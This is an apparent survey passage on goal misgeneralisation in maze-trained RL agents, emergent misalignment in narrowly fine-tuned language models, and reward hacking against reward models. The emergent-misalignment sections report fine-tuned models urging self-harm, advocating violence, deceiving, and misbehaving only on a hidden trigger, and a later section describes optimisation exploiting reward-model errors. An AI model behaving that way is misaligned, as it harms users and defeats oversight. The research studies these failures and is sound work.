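A few training levels that separate the goals may not be enough for an agent to learn the right one. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters attack, but it can pick up shields to protect itself. When an agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Its training could have distinguished the two goals, because apples earned a reward and shields never did. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

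Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many distinguishing levels are necessary. They use the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, which is the reward it loses there compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Ordinary training limits the average regret over the training levels. If that average is at most $\varepsilon$ and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing, the average regret on the distinguishing levels can be as high as $\varepsilon/\alpha$. In the earlier example, one maze in 200 was distinguishing, so an agent could fail completely on those mazes and still meet the limit $\varepsilon = 0.005$. If 10% were distinguishing, the same $\varepsilon$ would limit the average regret on them to 0.05.

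In the experiments, a simulated mouse trained in three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing; in the third, the threshold was about 1%. For example, suppose an agent trained on a million mazes where the cheese is usually in the corner, and 1% of them were distinguishing. It would have seen the cheese elsewhere about 10,000 times, yet would still tend to head for the corner. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere would therefore be familiar by any measure of distance.

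The kind of variety in the training levels matters too. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was slightly away from the corner in many of the training levels.

Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary, a program that selects levels where the current policy has high regret. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies more mazes where ignoring it loses reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal training of this kind prevents the failure. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level. Its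 average regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of those levels, however much the mix changes after training.

Practical versions keep a store of high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. One version also edits stored levels to make new ones. In the corner maze, when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal, while ordinary training failed. The strongest combination, which edited levels and computed regret exactly, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

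Calculating exact regret requires the best possible reward, which is rarely known. The usual estimate replaces it with the highest reward the agent has earned on the level. This estimate worked poorly in the third kind of maze, where the mouse uses keys to open chests. The distinguishing levels in this maze have few chests, so the mouse seldom earns a high reward by chance and the estimate is too low. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

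The adversarial approach also needs a way to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one, and a correct reward on those levels. But ranking levels by how much reward the agent loses on them is better suited to finding wrong goals than ranking them by how unusual they look.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which goal an agent will pursue when its training is consistent with several. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on only one object, while others trained on one and then a second. Some mazes contained a distractor object that earned no reward.

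The study covered 298 agents, each with its own training history. Brown and Young placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes. A colour and two shapes in these tests had never been goals in training.

The agents' choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training on one object usually affected an agent's behaviour more towards other objects of the same shape than towards those of the same colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

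Their method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. An object is a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten changing numbers, called latent variables. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and records how easily the network learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. Offered objects $a$ and $b$, the simulated agent reaches $a$ first with probability

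$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

Each stage of training adjusts $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal $g$. Let $p = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$ be the probability of reaching it when there is no distractor. The simulation increases

$$J = p + \tau \left[ -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p) \right]$$

in small steps. The term in brackets is the entropy of the choice, and it stops $p$ from rising all the way to 1. The gradient works out as

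$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v_g)\, p(1-p)\, S^\top \phi_g.$$

So $w$ moves in a single direction until the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The final position is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_g^{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^\top \phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi_g,$$

and the next stage starts from there.

For a simple example, suppose that features do not affect one another (so $S$ is the identity matrix), that all values start at zero, and that $1/\tau$ is 1.4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because of its colour, so a second stage on red crosses has to add only another 0.7, divided equally between red and cross:

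| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The agent in the second row would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it trained on crosses last. The real agents showed the same effects. A feature common to both goals gained value, the new feature gained less than it would have alone, and reversing the training order changed the result.

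Brown and Young estimated $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value from the observed choices. With their estimates, an agent trained only on red crosses and offered a blue cross and a red diamond should reach the blue cross first about 56% of the time, the red diamond 12%, and neither 32%. But color outweighed shape in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The relative strength of features therefore has to be measured for each kind of network and task.

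The next table compares the method with simpler ones. KL divergence measures the mismatch between predicted and observed choices and is zero for a perfect prediction. The last column gives the share of pairs, again without near-ties, for which the method predicted the preferred object:

| Prediction | KL divergence | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
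| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | none |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | not given |

The last row shows the best result possible for any method that gives each object a fixed score, and latent policy gradients close about 79% of the gap between equal probabilities and that result. The method also did well on training histories unlike those used to fit it. When it was fitted only on single-stage agents, its KL divergence on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. Accuracy falls from 87.7% to 79.0% when it is measured only on the relative preference between the two objects, ignoring how often the agent reaches neither.

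The result was weaker for the last stage alone, so a measure of distance from only the most recent training data would leave out earlier stages that still affect the agent's choices.

All the agents shared one network design and one training algorithm, had at most two stages of training, and learned to find simple objects in mazes. The method also needs the observed choices of many similar agents to estimate $S$, and collecting these would take a lot of compute for large models.

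## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, and it can change the model's behaviour on prompts that look nothing like those examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure computer code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data.

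After fine-tuning on narrow data, a model answers some prompts badly and others normally. Several studies from 2026 examine whether a prompt's position in the model's feature space predicts a bad answer.

### Distance from the fine-tuning prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured each prompt's position before any fine-tuning took place:

1. Run the original model on the fine-tuning prompts, and record its activations (the feature vector at a middle layer) at the last token, or piece of text, of each prompt. Average these vectors to get the centroid $\mu$.
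2. Record the activations $a(x)$ for each test prompt $x$ in the same way, and compute its distance from the centroid:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{a(x) \cdot \mu}{\lVert a(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

3. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompts, and have another language model, GPT-5.4, rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.
4. Sort the test prompts by distance, group them into bins of at most 20, and correlate the bins' average harm scores with distance.

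The 822 test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' requests. Li, Dai and colleagues kept only prompts that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil. They tested six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, in 12 combinations of model and data. Four combinations used insecure code, four used bad medical advice, two used risky financial advice and two used reckless advice on extreme sports.

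In all 12 fine-tuned models, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and harm score averaged −0.73, and the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, averaged −0.72. Before fine-tuning, the same models' average Spearman correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

These correlations are across bins of prompts, and averaging within a bin removes most of the variation between single prompts. If that variation is random and the trend is linear, a correlation of −0.22 across single prompts would produce −0.72 across bins of 20 prompts. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation between single prompts. The main correlations also come from the best layer for each model, although the relation held across many layers.

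Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, with activations averaged over the response, and with all 2,000 prompts instead of the 822 they had selected. Euclidean distance failed for Gemma fine-tuned on insecure code, where prompts farther from the centroid drew more harmful answers. Gemma's activation vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction but varied widely in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length. Cosine distance, which ignores length, recovered the usual pattern. Normalizing features helped Mahalanobis detectors in image classifiers for a similar reason. The study did not test Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

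The open-endedness of the prompts could explain part of the result, because a request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. GPT-5.4 scored how open-ended each test prompt was. For insecure code, these scores had no strong relation to distance, so open-endedness cannot easily account for the correlation there. For the three advice datasets, which supplied eight of the 12 combinations, the more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the fine-tuning data.

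*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this alternative. The researchers had a language model judge how much room each prompt left for a coherent harmful answer, and prompts with more room had higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning. The weak correlation before fine-tuning does not rule out this explanation, because open-endedness may matter only once a model has started giving harmful answers. Separating the effects of open-endedness and distance would require comparing equally open-ended prompts at different distances.

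An experiment on data format provides more direct evidence. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as coding tasks, and rewrote insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. They then tested the fine-tuned models on Betley and colleagues' original questions, which are conversational. The coding versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational ones. The coding datasets also lay far from the advice datasets in activation space, so format strongly affected position as well as misalignment.

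Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged but made the harm scores for a single question vary by roughly 50 to 75 points. Across three fine-tuned models, the correlation between distance and harm ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for added tokens and from −0.23 to +0.07 for paraphrases.

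A fitted direction did better. This was a vector $v$, fitted by ridge regression so that $(a(x) - \mu) \cdot v$ best matched the harm scores of the 822 prompts. On the altered questions, the correlations between $(a(x) - \mu) \cdot v$ and harm ranged from 0.33 to 0.75. However, fitting $v$ requires harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so unlike distance, it cannot be used to predict harm before fine-tuning.

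### Predictions from the test prompt alone

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted a fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from its activations on each test prompt before fine-tuning. They squared the activations' projections onto 150 random directions, then used these values to predict the scores with a lasso, a linear regression that drops weak predictors. The method does not measure distance from the fine-tuning data.

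The lasso explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on prompts left out of the fit, equivalent to correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 across single prompts without binning. These figures are not directly comparable with those for distance, because Zhang and colleagues averaged 50 or 100 answers per prompt, which removes much of the randomness in single answers. As a control, they shuffled the scores 200 times and refitted the model each time. None of the refitted models did as well as the original, and they typically explained none of the variation.

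The lasso may simply have learned which prompts are risky for any model. Activations from the pretrained model, before its training to follow instructions and avoid harm, predicted the scores about as well as the finished model's activations did. The pretrained model's harmlessness scores also correlated at about 0.3 with the fine-tuned models' scores on the two larger sets of test questions. But the same questions received different scores after fine-tuning on different data, so the prompt alone does not determine the harm.

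In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning shifted the activations of each training prompt, and found the 128 main directions of those shifts. They then used these directions to reconstruct the shifts of test prompts at the last prompt token. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true shifts. Fine-tuning on narrow data therefore moved unrelated prompts in much the same directions as the training prompts.

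They also measured how much of a test prompt's original activation lay in the space that the training prompts occupied:

$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{\lVert V^\top (a(x) - \mu) \rVert}{\lVert a(x) - \mu \rVert}$$

The columns of $V$ are the 128 directions in which the training prompts' activations varied most before fine-tuning. At layer 32 of 64, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts matched, compared with 3% when random directions replaced $V$. At the last layer, the curve using $V$ explained only 26%. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens also weakened the relation.

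This is good evidence that a prompt's position before fine-tuning helps determine how its activations will move. It is less direct evidence about harm, because two prompts can shift in the same direction even if only one answer becomes dangerous. The activation results also come from only three combinations of data and test questions, on two closely related Qwen models.

### Whether good behaviour carries over in the same way

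The path-kernel formula suggests why similarity to a centroid could matter. For a linear model in which every fine-tuning example has the same error $e$ (the output minus its target), one small training step of size $\eta$ on half the average squared error changes the output at $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\, e\; \mu \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\mu$ is now the mean of the examples' feature vectors. If all feature vectors have the same length, the size of the change depends only on the cosine similarity between $x$ and the centroid. Its direction depends on $e$, which reflects what the examples teach. A real language model has changing features and takes many steps, so this is only a sketch.

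On this account, the closer a prompt is to the fine-tuning data, the more the trained behaviour carries over to it, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Closeness therefore does not always mean fewer errors. An image classifier tends to be more accurate near its training data because most of the labels there are correct. Here the examples teach harmful answers, so the closest prompts get the most harmful answers, and a monitor that treated closeness as a sign of safety would miss them.

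If the account is right, fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts should not cause misalignment. Domingues and colleagues tested this in EMERGE, a benchmark of emergent misalignment, by pairing 12 of their 13 harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts but harmless answers. Fine-tuning on the controls produced almost no misalignment.

Fine-tuning may weaken a model's earlier safety training as well as spread the behaviour in the examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some.

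To test which kind of similarity matters, Askin and colleagues built 12 datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). After fine-tuning a model on harmful answers from one dataset, they tested it on all 12. Misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. It also carried over strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

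They found the same pattern in artificial data, where they could vary task similarity and topic similarity separately. The importance of task is consistent with Li, Dai and colleagues' finding about format. A distance based mainly on subject matter could miss differences in task.

The account also predicts that fine-tuning on good answers will mainly repair behaviour on similar prompts. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from each of the 12 datasets. Most of these datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero across a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it, so the repair spread to dissimilar prompts much more than the misalignment had.

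The scoring may explain some of this asymmetry. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100, so slightly higher scores across all answers could eliminate most misaligned cases. The models also had extensive safety training before the harmful fine-tuning, and a few good examples may be enough to restore its effects. Either way, distance from the latest fine-tuning data is not enough to predict behaviour, just as the last training stage alone was not enough for the maze agents.

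Models fine-tuned on different datasets appear to become misaligned partly through the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They identified the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to misalignment in each version, and three of these heads were the same in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model lowered the misalignment rate from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers reduced it much less or not at all.

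*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a small set of parameters before fine-tuning reduced misalignment on other topics, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. In most cases, removing parameters identified with one dataset also worked for another.

Li, Dai and colleagues found limits to this sharing. In Olmo, the directions in activation space associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (cosine 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Haseeb and Tahir used only the advice datasets, which lie close together in activation space, so their result may not extend to code. Even if the mechanism is shared, distance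 could still matter, because a prompt's closeness to the training data could affect how strongly it engages that mechanism.

### A learned goal or a change in answers

Emergent misalignment would resemble the CoinRun agent's failure if a fine-tuned model consistently pursued a harmful goal across situations. Most studies cannot test whether models do this, because they score single answers to a small set of questions and report the share that a judge finds misaligned.

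EMERGE replaces this share with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items, and for each model it excludes those from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise of 0.2 therefore scores 0.5 if the rate starts at 0.6, but only 0.2 if it starts at 0. This matters for deception, which had the largest shift on nine of the 13 datasets but already had rates between 0.46 and 0.70 before fine-tuning.

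Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following fell by 6.7 percentage points.

Models with the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but the fine-tuning still raised discrimination by 0.18. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that every dataset instils the same harmful goal, although different datasets could instil different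 goals.

Li, Dai and colleagues also argue against the popular idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models under an instruction to be evil, or after eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code prompts:

| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
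|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

On average, only the fine-tuned models showed the negative relation. But Olmo showed it just as strongly when told to be evil, so the test does not cleanly distinguish the effect of fine-tuning from that of a persona. The large effect of random tokens is better evidence against a stable goal, since the same question could get a harmless or a very harmful answer depending on which random tokens came at the end.

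Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence establishes how often a model does something under stated conditions.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably causes some harm in realistic use.
- Causal evidence establishes why it happens, by intervening and ruling out other explanations.

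By this standard, the EMERGE scores and the link between distance and harm are behavioural evidence. The experiments that replaced attention heads or removed parameters are causal evidence about a mechanism, but a mechanism can produce harmful text without representing a goal.

Gupta and colleagues also found that measured misalignment rates depend on how answers are scored. The same answers gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9% with different judges and slightly different thresholds. When they fine-tuned a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and fine-tuning on crude toilet humour produced 4.5%. A rate of about 5% may therefore show only that unusual data disturbed the model. Three people worked on both the critique and EMERGE, so the two papers are not independent.

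None of these tests gives a model a series of choices in which it could pursue a goal despite obstacles, so they neither establish nor rule out a learned goal. They are evidence of a change in how models answer, which varies with the data, the prompt and the wording. Low scores on a standard test are not conclusive either. Domingues and colleagues cite models that pass such tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

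### Where reward models become unreliable

Distance from training data also matters for reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score answers. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose the best of several answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model must not only fit the existing comparisons well but also be reliable on the answers that optimization leads to.

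Choosing the answer with the highest score tends to select one that the reward model overrates. If the model's errors on 512 equally good answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, the chosen answer's score will be about three standard deviations too high on average. Answers unlike those in the reward model's training data may have larger errors, which makes them more likely to be chosen. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward hacking.

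Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's features $T$ on typical answers. Where the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the corrected score is

$$\hat r(x, y) - \lambda \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They trained $P$ on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the share of correct answers when each method chose among 512:

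| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty also prevented most of the decline in accuracy that came with more candidate answers. The reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates. Predicting a random network's features worked less well than predicting the reward model's own. Its best result, in a separate comparison, was 74.9% with 512 candidates.

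On the other two test sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. The penalty may therefore have helped because typical answers are more often correct, rather than by identifying the reward model's errors.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more formal version of the same idea, subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward. When the reward is linear in fixed features, this uncertainty is proportional to the square root of the leverage, which is closely related to Mahalanobis distance.

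Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use Mahalanobis distance directly. They train a reward model to compress each answer into features that keep information about human preference and discard the rest. They then fit a mean and covariance to the features of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much farther from this distribution than normal answers. Subtracting the distance from the reward during training improved the final models in most comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. On one set of prompts about harmful requests, a Llama 2 model trained with this penalty won 39% of comparisons against one trained without it and lost 16%.

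Miao and colleagues did not find the pattern in standard reward models, so it depended on the compressed features. They also measured distance from the earlier language model's answers, while the reward model was trained on a separate set of human comparisons. A large distance therefore indicates that training has moved the language model away from its earlier answers, but not necessarily to where the reward model lacks data.
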